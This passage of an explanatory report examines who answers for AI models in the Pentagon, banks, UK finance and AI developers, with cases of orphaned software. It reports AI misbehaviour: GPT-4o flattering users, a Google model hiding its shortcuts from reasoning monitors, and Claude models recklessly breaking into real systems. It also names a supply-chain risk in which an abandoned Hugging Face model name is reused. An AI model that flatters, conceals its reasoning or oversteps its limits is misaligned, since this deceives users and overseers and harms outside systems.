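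The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which drew on Army doctrine and training materials. In 2025 it added a separate workspace that now offers more than 23 commercial models. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a single platform for the whole department. The services responded in different ways, as DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) describes.

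| Tool | Who ran it | What happened after GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | Closed on December 31, 2025 |
| CamoGPT | Army | Kept for research and for testing AI agents |
| Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army | Kept for use across the Army |
| Older tools | Marine Corps | The Marine Corps began moving to GenAI.mil |
| Ask Hamilton | Coast Guard | Kept and improved alongside GenAI.mil |

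When the Air Force shut down NIPRGPT, users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. They would lose access to their chat histories, and uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force said official products should already be in its official records and that it was still finalizing a plan for the stored data. Unless the Air Force kept the chats, an investigator looking into how an officer wrote a memo may find the memo but not the prompts or answers behind it.

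GenAI.mil started with Gemini alone. In February 2026, the department announced that it would add ChatGPT (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's models had also been planned for the portal before the administration ordered agencies to stop using them.

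Because the platform is shared, the department knows which suppliers are on it, and staff in every service can report a fault to the same place. But a very large number of people also depend on it. The CDAO says more than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it. Listing each agent separately would overwhelm an inventory of 378 use cases. Many of the agents probably do trivial things and don't need an entry, but as with the chat tools at Veterans Affairs, someone has to find the few that are important enough to list.

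### The department's case for speed

In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues for moving fast and letting small teams lead. He describes military AI as a race and says commercial models improve so quickly that the military can't rely on ones that are months or years old. He also argues that small teams that try AI in the field and hear from users within days will learn faster than central planners. He accepts the added risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

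The strategy requires the CDAO to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. It sets up seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil. Each project has a single accountable leader who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. Every service chief and combatant commander must also name an AI integration lead.

Some of this is better for accountability than what the auditors found. Each project has a named leader and a superior who asks questions every month and can affect its funding, which comes close to Bovens's definition. But under the strategy, those questions should mainly be about speed, use and effect on the mission. A leader who spent two months investigating strange outputs would look slow. Questions about the mission might reveal a fault, but only one bad enough to affect it.

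Frequent updates also leave less time to notice problems. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every three months. A unit that checks 500 outputs a month needs about two months to detect a rise in its error rate from 2 to 3 percent. It would then have a month to act before the next version arrived and it had to start counting again. The new version would sometimes fix the fault, but the unit would still need to check.

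The strategy also changes the CDAO's power over components. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and a component that refuses has seven days to justify itself to the under secretary. The CDAO gets no similar power to make a component stop using a model. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not set by law, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The 2022 Responsible AI plan is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

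### What Congress required in section 1533

The board cannot waive section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy. The section's text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires the department to create a cross-functional team. The CDAO leads the team, which includes representatives of the military services, combatant commands and chief information officers.

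The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and how often to validate a model. It must also design a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI, and ways for components to work together on testing and deployment.

Separately, the secretary must choose organizations to act as functional leads for AI in particular areas of work. The secretary might choose the Defense Health Agency for medical AI, for example. The CDAO is the lead for business systems and must give the whole department guidance on commercial models. A good functional lead could notice that two services were having the same trouble with similar tools, which nobody at the IRS could do. But the law does not require functional leads to monitor systems, and does not explicitly let them stop one.

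| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the functional leads |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| June 30, 2030 | Choose a successor to the team, which ends that December |

Public information does not make clear whether the department met the June 2026 deadline. The law requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of setting up the team, but does not require a public announcement. The lack of one is therefore only weak evidence that the department missed the deadline.

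The definition of a "major" system leaves out some important AI. The system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm. A targeting tool with 40 users would not qualify, however dangerous its mistakes. The law also excludes AI used only for research or testing and not deployed for operations. The Army now describes CamoGPT as a research and development tool, although thousands of people reportedly use it every day. If they use it for real work, the exclusion probably shouldn't cover it, but the label gives the Army a basis for arguing that it does.

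The CDAO also has to carry out both the law and the strategy, which are in tension. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy officer's guide for program managers, contrasts the order to adopt AI at wartime speed with the law's binding requirements for assessment teams and security. A model released in January 2026 should have reached users by February, 16 months before the framework for assessing it is due. The CDAO has to speed up the adoption of new models and lead the team that assesses them, while most of its Responsible AI posts are empty.

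In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed two further measures that would help, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including cases that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Pentagon would then have a place to record the kind of error that the veterans' hospitals had no category for. The other would put the 30-day goal for new AI systems into law, but also require a registry of their versions, performance and security status. The registry would cover only platforms that serve several parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, so it would leave out a model inside a contractor's product that a single program uses.

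## Do large companies know who answers for their models?

Long before chatbots existed, banks kept lists of their models and the people responsible for them. A bank uses models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate what a bond is worth and how much money it could lose tomorrow, and a wrong answer can cost billions. The banks' system, called model risk management, requires more detail than the federal AI inventories do. But it is poorly suited to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), and US regulators have now excluded generative AI from it.

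### How banks keep track of models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a formula that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column.

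The regulators worried that a model might be wrong, or that people might use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit, as unit D did when it ranked restaurant kitchens with a complaint sorter.

SR 11-7 asked each bank to keep an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. Business lines could keep their own lists, but someone had to maintain one for the whole bank. Each entry gave the model's purpose, actual use, inputs, any restrictions on its use, and when it was last updated and validated. It also named the people responsible for developing and validating the model. A federal agency, by comparison, only has to give an email address for each use of AI.

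The business unit that used a model generally owned its risk. That unit had to make sure the model was validated before anyone relied on it and that staff used it only as approved. The validators had to be independent, meaning that they neither built the model nor stood to gain from its approval. The regulators called the validators' job "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and enough influence to get faults fixed.

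Validation meant examining the model's design, data and assumptions, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its estimates with what later happened. For example, if a model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers, or about 200, will default and 290 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the validator has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has worsened. The bank had to validate the model again after a material change, and check at least once a year whether the existing validation was still good enough.

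Banks also had to validate models they bought. They could ask the vendor for its test results, try the product on their own customers and plan what to do if the vendor withdrew it.

All this can exist on paper and still fail, as it did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, introduced a new model of how much the office could lose in a day, and the estimate fell by about half. According to the bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, staff ran part of the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. The developer meant one formula to divide a change in rates by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result and understated how volatile markets were. The developer worked for the office whose risk the model measured, and the bank's reviewers approved the model without catching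 the mistake. The office later lost about $6 billion. The task force could still work out who had built the model, who had approved it and when.

If the invented department were a bank under SR 11-7, its inventory would list B's version as a tool for sorting complaints. D's ranking would be a new use that needed its own validation, but D would still have to report it. The rule on material changes has a similar weakness when a supplier owns the model, because a bank can't revalidate after a change it doesn't know about. An annual review is also slow, since some of the online services that Chauvin and colleagues watched changed within weeks.

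### What replaced SR 11-7?

The three regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, along with several related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators' new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, clear roles and vendors' products, but it defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method, and leaves out generative AI and AI agents. According to the bulletin announcing it, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance will mostly be relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

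The regulators say they left out generative AI because it is new and changing fast. This is partly reasonable, since validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones but have no equivalent test for a letter to a customer. But owners most often lack control over their models when those models are generative. It is also unclear which models the exclusion covers. Unit B fine-tuned a generative model to output only an urgency rating. If a bank did the same with loan applications, its model might count as generative AI, which the guidance excludes, or as a quantitative estimate, which it covers. A manager who wanted less paperwork could reasonably argue that it was generative AI.

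In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, got a set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

Then on November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the present administration's official term for all AI.) The framework is the closest thing US national banks now have to model risk guidance for generative AI. Its 16 components include accountability, vendor risk, performance monitoring and testing. It starts with a documented purpose and a list of what the system may do.

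In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by what could happen if a system fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than the one in the April guidance, because coverage there depends on how a system works. Under the framework, it wouldn't matter whether B's version counts as generative. D's copy would be riskier than B's identical original, because more depends on what D does with it.

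The framework is also weak because much of it describes what banks "could" or "may" do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | Guidance of April 2026 | OCC framework of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Withdrawn | In force | In force |
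| Generative AI | Fits only if the output is a quantitative estimate | Left out | Covered |
| Written mainly for | Banks and their examiners | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
| If a bank ignores it | Examiners could criticize the bank | No criticism for that alone | No new requirements to break |

Britain has taken the opposite approach. *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (regalert.today, 2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies its model risk principles whatever the technology. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a chatbot. British banks therefore have to apply the principles whether or not a system is generative, which means using principles designed for credit and market models on software that somebody else runs.

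### How well do financial firms understand what they buy?

Large companies find it hard to know who answers for their models, according to the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regulators published the results on October 26 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

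Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Among the systems firms rated most material (most important to their business or finances), the share was 53 percent, up from 35 percent two years earlier. These figures and those on understanding come from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

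| What firms reported in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Deep knowledge of AI systems they developed themselves | 77% |
| Deep knowledge of AI systems from third parties | 24% |
| Relying on vendors' assurances and contracts | 81% |
| Difficulty applying model risk principles to vendors' models | 54% |
| Difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence | 49% |

The 77 percent figure is probably too high, because the firms were rating themselves and few people like to tell their regulator that they don't understand their own systems. The gap between the first two rows is harder to dismiss, since the same firms gave both answers. It suggests that for more than half of the most important systems, the person who answers for the model is often repeating what the vendor said.

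Firms have far more AI to keep track of than they did in 2024. They rated 16 percent of their systems as highly material that year and about 7 percent in 2026, yet the number of such systems rose, so the total number of systems in the survey must have more than doubled. Some of that increase comes from having 196 respondents instead of 118, but the average per respondent also rose by roughly a quarter or more. The average is a poor guide to the typical firm, because almost half reported ten or fewer systems, while ten firms accounted for 43 percent of the total. The regulators also caution against comparing editions too closely, since the respondents and the questions changed.

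Generative AI made up 56 percent of the reported systems. If large US banks use a similar mix, the April guidance on model risk would not cover more than half of their AI.

The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, asked firms who was accountable for their AI. Of the firms already using AI, 84 percent had somebody responsible for their overall approach to it. When asked who answered for particular uses and their outputs, 72 percent named executives, 64 percent named developers and data scientists, and 57 percent named the business staff who use them. Most gave three or more answers. These firms may have divided responsibility sensibly, with developers answering for the design and business staff for the use, or they may have Thompson's problem of many hands, where each group expects another to act. The survey doesn't show which, because it didn't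 ask what each group would have to do if something went wrong.

Firms have also adopted AI policies more widely than they have put them into practice. DIGIT notes that in 2026, 94 percent of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. SR 11-7 treated monitoring as part of validation, so by its standards many of these firms would have incomplete validation. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published that same month, gave examples of good and poor practice. A press alert quoted in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarized the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

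British regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four were designated as hosts or sellers of computing, and the list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks are still responsible for checking their own suppliers under this regime, as Wraight points out.

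### AI that staff use without approval

Companies surveyed about their AI can't report the AI they don't know about. In 2024, the British firms listed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most. To learn about AI that employees brought in themselves, researchers have to ask the employees.

The largest such survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published with the consulting firm KPMG in 2025. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking their employer's rules on its use, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. About 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Only about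 40 percent said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

People tend to underreport breaking rules, even in anonymous surveys, so the true share could be higher. But the question covers both serious and trivial violations. An employee might break the rules by pasting a customer's tax return into a free chatbot, or just by asking it to fix the grammar of a lunch invitation.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have better data on how employers handle chatbot use, though only for Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked the answers to official employment records. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83 percent had used chatbots for work, compared with 47 percent of those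 whose employers didn't encourage it. The second group weren't necessarily breaking any rules, since their employers may not have forbidden chatbots. But an employer that had taken no position on chatbots, and so had no reason to list any, could expect nearly half of its staff in these jobs to have used one.

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, found that only about 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools. This finding got more attention than either of the studies above. The report is based on interviews with 52 organizations and a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences. That is enough to show that the practice is common, but people who attend such conferences aren't typical, and a company counts toward the 90 percent even if only a few of its workers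 use these tools.

Unregistered agents are harder to count, since an agent can keep running after the employee who set it up has forgotten about it or left. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, 80 percent of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover only the agents that firms know about. Published counts of unknown agents tend to come from companies that sell software for finding them, and these companies benefit from reporting large numbers.

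GAO's audit of the Internal Revenue Service is a better model for measuring the problem. A company could likewise check its inventory against its own records. Suppose its inventory lists 80 agents, a search of its network traffic finds 60, and 30 appear in both. If listed and unlisted agents are equally easy to detect, the search should have caught the same share of both. It caught 30 of the 80 listed agents, or 37.5 percent, so the 60 it found in total suggest that about 160 agents exist:

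80 × 60 / 30 = 160

The inventory would then be missing about half of the agents. But the teams careful enough to register their agents probably also run them on the company network, where a search can find them. If so, the true number is higher than 160.

### When several teams shape one model

Even at an AI developer, knowledge about a large model can be scattered across the many teams that work on it, as developers' own accounts of what went wrong show. A developer should still have the easiest time answering for a model, because it can see the training data, the instructions and the history of changes.

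On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

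The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. In SR 11-7's terms, the expert testers had the competence to challenge the model but not enough influence. They were right, but they couldn't quantify their concern, a common problem for validators of generative AI.

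Users noticed within days and posted examples. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged the problem on April 27. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It hadn't announced the update in detail because it expected the effects to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a business whose staff wrote letters with it that weekend would have had no notice of the change. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

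xAI's two explanations of Grok's behavior in 2025 blamed very different things. On May 14, Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the account's system prompt in the early morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and had got around the company's review of such changes. It did not name the person. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

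A similar change had come to light in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI. Thompson's point about organizational faults applies here. Even if the first unauthorized prompt change by an employee was a surprise, whoever ran the review process should have expected another.

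On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed software, saying on July 12 that an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account had brought back old instructions telling the bot to be blunt, match the tone of the posts it was answering and reply like a human. Grok therefore imitated extremist posts. The update was live for about 16 hours before xAI switched off the account's replies. xAI said the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

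That may be accurate, and it is useful to anyone who uses the same model through the programming interface. But most people were asking a broader question about who was responsible. Somebody wrote those instructions, and somebody released the update without checking what it did. xAI had blamed an unnamed person in May, but in July it gave a cause without saying who was responsible, much like the "bugs" that Nissenbaum described. The safeguards it had announced in May were mostly about people editing prompts, so they were a poor defense against an update to the surrounding code. The monitoring team should have helped, but Grok went on posting until the afternoon.

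The two newest cases happened in training and testing, where outsiders would have had little chance of noticing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Developers read this text to check what a model is doing. After the penalty, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

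This kind of change is particularly awkward for a company with many teams. Suppose one team runs the training and another reads the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. If the second team doesn't know about the penalty, it will see a 61 percent improvement and may well become less vigilant. The first team's mistake alters the model and also makes its reasoning unreliable as a way for the second team to notice the problem. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models at least gave openly hostile answers. Google deserves credit for publishing the numbers, which it gave as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

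Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration and the models, which it judged had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Dividing the blame this way seems right. A person should have checked the connection, so blaming only the model would be Nissenbaum's "blame the computer" excuse, and if only the connection were fixed, the models would still be reckless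 the next time someone got a setting wrong. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model's behavior in tests of that model, and the owners of the systems that Claude entered took no part in the tests or the assessment. The assessment also does not cover a separate incident that government testers in Britain reported.

| Incident | What changed or went wrong | How it came to light | Who answered publicly |
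|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI combined several training changes | Users complained; some testers had doubts before release | Altman, then OpenAI in two posts |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person changed the system prompt | Users saw the replies | xAI, in a post on X |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update brought back old instructions | Users saw the replies | xAI, in posts on X |
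| Google training run, October 2026 report | A penalty reached the model's reasoning by accident | Google disclosed it | Google, in its safety report |
| Claude cybersecurity tests, 2026 | A misconfiguration gave test models internet access | Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic, in its assessment |

In all five cases the developer eventually gave an explanation, whereas the Small Business Administration gave GAO none for its unpublished inventory. The developer also chose what to explain and when. Users could force the developers of ChatGPT and Grok to respond because they could see and share the bad answers, but nobody outside Google could have done the same for a training run there.

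### Auditors by the end of December

Outside auditors might be able to find out who answers for a large company's models. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division now makes Grok. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

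These dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's bad report has no automatic legal consequence, though it could embarrass a company or interest its investors and customers.

Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before anyone has to define the minimum controls. That may not matter much if the auditors spend January learning how each company works. They could start with the kind of record that banks kept under SR 11-7, showing which teams can change a model, its instructions or its test environment, who has to approve each change, and whether a tester who suspects a problem can delay a release.

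## How does a model come to have no owner?

Most models with no owner probably used to have one. Somebody built or bought the model and got it approved, and then that person, office or supplier went away while the model kept running. A list of the people who can change a model also goes out of date when one of them leaves.

The invented department could lose track of its models in any of these ways.

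| What happens | What still runs | What knowledge goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who fine-tuned M for unit B takes another job | B's version and D's copy of it | Why B labeled some old complaints urgent, and which faults the analyst had already noticed |
| The department splits B between two new offices | The same two models | Which office should retrain them, and who accepted the risk |
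| The contract for C's product ends | Nothing, or an old version if the department keeps a license | Which model is inside, and how the contractor set it up |
| Unit A tries an add-on to its chat tool and never closes the pilot | Accounts, saved prompts and links to shared folders | What the pilot was meant to prove, and whether it did |
| The developer withdraws M | B's and D's versions, if they are on the department's own machines | How the original M behaved, which B would need for comparison |

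### When the people go

Departures do the most damage when only one person understands a model. Suppose each person who understands B's version has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that a lone expert leaves within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. With two experts who leave independently, the chance that both have gone by then is 0.39², or about 15 percent.

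A second expert protects much less against a reorganization or mass layoffs than against one person leaving, because both experts can lose their jobs at once. The Internal Revenue Service lost 63 AI staff and put 14 uses of AI on hold, and somebody still has to restart them or shut them down.

A successor can copy the files and rerun the old tests, but can't learn from them why earlier choices were made. If B's analyst marked every complaint about shellfish as urgent because of one bad summer, the next person will see only that the model rates shellfish complaints oddly high, and won't know whether to correct it.

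After a reorganization, looking after a model may no longer be anyone's job, even if everyone who understands it still works at the organization. Pilots can also end up without an owner, because few people plan a handover for a project that is supposed to end. The "pilot" label in the federal inventory doesn't show whether a pilot is new or has been forgotten.

When a supplier withdraws, the effect depends on where the model runs. If A's chat tool uses M through the developer's service, the tool will stop working or switch to another model, and somebody may well notice. B's version on the department's machines will keep running, possibly for years, with nobody outside the department to fix it or answer questions about it.

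### A contract-review tool at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work on March 17 for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. By the next day, he had used AI to help write a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could do without. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organization, obtained the code and the contracts the tool flagged.

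The tool gave older OpenAI models roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The instructions were to spare contracts for direct patient care and label expendable ones "MUNCHABLE". They did not cover how VA works or which contracts the law requires. The tool also relied on the model for each contract's value, although public databases had the correct figures. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged part of VA's purchasing system as munchable. According to ProPublica, it also flagged a contract for internet connectivity.

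The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that VA had since canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. That does not prove the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia said he only passed a list to VA employees, and that no contract ended without human review. VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many people inside VA told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. One of the reporters later told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the team had asked, "Who was responsible for deciding all these things?" They went to Lavingia to find out.

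By then DOGE had dismissed Lavingia, less than two months into the job, after he gave an interview about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool, and there seems to be no later public statement about what happened to it. It may have been left without an owner, but VA may also have dropped it, or another employee may have taken it over.

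The models behind the tool still had a developer, but the code and instructions around them had lost their author. More knowledge survived than usual because Lavingia had published a version of the code in late March, which let outsiders see what he had told the model to do. He said VA staff later corrected the tool's errors, but correcting its output doesn't fix the code, so anyone who ran the published version again could get the same kinds of mistakes. Lavingia said he would never recommend that someone run his code and do what it says.

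In June 2025, two senators asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and AI's role in them, Government Executive (2025) reported. The resulting review, published in September 2026, found that VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). VA did not have a database to track the terminations until April 2025, after Lavingia had written and published the tool. To trace an early cancellation back to the tool, an investigator would probably have to piece together emails and lists in different formats.

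Human review may not have been much of a safeguard either. On February 21, before the tool existed, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found VA generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. However, following those rules does not show that VA chose the right contracts to terminate.

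VA's experience also shows how fast an organization can lose its contractors' knowledge. Early in 2025, it canceled contracts with at least six companies that were helping to introduce its new electronic health record. Federal News Network (2025) reported that by the time VA reversed some of the cancellations, many of the companies had already laid off staff. A contractor who had fixed errors in veterans' accounts told ProPublica that nobody was left at VA to do that work. These contracts were for ordinary software, and a new contractor would probably find a fine-tuned model even harder to take over.

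### Knight Capital's leftover code

Leaving unused components in ordinary software can also cause large losses. Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, code it had stopped using nine years earlier began to trade again, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described how the failure happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The code was a function called Power Peg, part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter tracked the shares bought or sold so that Power Peg would stop once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest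 Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no switch attached to an order, that had once turned on older code called Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg, as it intended. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which left Power Peg in place there, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

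When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused flag set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's own systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources.

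Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg began to run on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the fault. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using leftover test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems might be relying on something outdated. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

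### What carries over to models?

The same kind of accident could easily happen with a model. Suppose B replaces its complaint sorter with a better version on seven servers and misses the eighth. The new version gets 2 percent of complaints wrong and the old one gets 10 percent wrong. If the servers share the work equally, the overall error rate is

(7 × 2% + 1 × 10%) / 8 = 3%

As in the earlier examples, B would probably dismiss a rise from 2 to 3 percent as chance. Checking each server separately would show a much clearer difference, but B would need some reason to suspect the servers.

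A repair like Knight's can fail with AI models too. When a new model misbehaves, the obvious response is to go back to the old one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025, but the version it restored had been in use a few days earlier. If B's experts have left and the last version has sat unused for two years, going back to it is risky, since the complaints will have changed even if the model hasn't.

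Knight's case differs from that of an AI model in other ways. Investigators could read Knight's code and find the 2005 change that disabled the counter. A model has no equivalent line of code, and retesting is less conclusive because a model can pass a test and still behave badly on other tasks. Hosted models are also unlikely to lie dormant for nine years, since suppliers retire them much sooner, but a copy of the weights on an organization's own server could.

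The biggest difference is probably how soon anyone notices. Knight's losses were so large and fast that staff had to look for the cause that morning. An orphaned model that ranks restaurant kitchens badly still produces a normal-looking list every day, and people who eat at the restaurants it ranks too low don't know the list exists.

### A new model under an old name

An outsider can also take over the name of an abandoned model. Many developers get models from Hugging Face, a website where people and organizations publish them. Each model's full name combines the publisher's name with the model's own, and software often uses that full name to fetch the model automatically. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the publisher's name and put a different model under the same full name.

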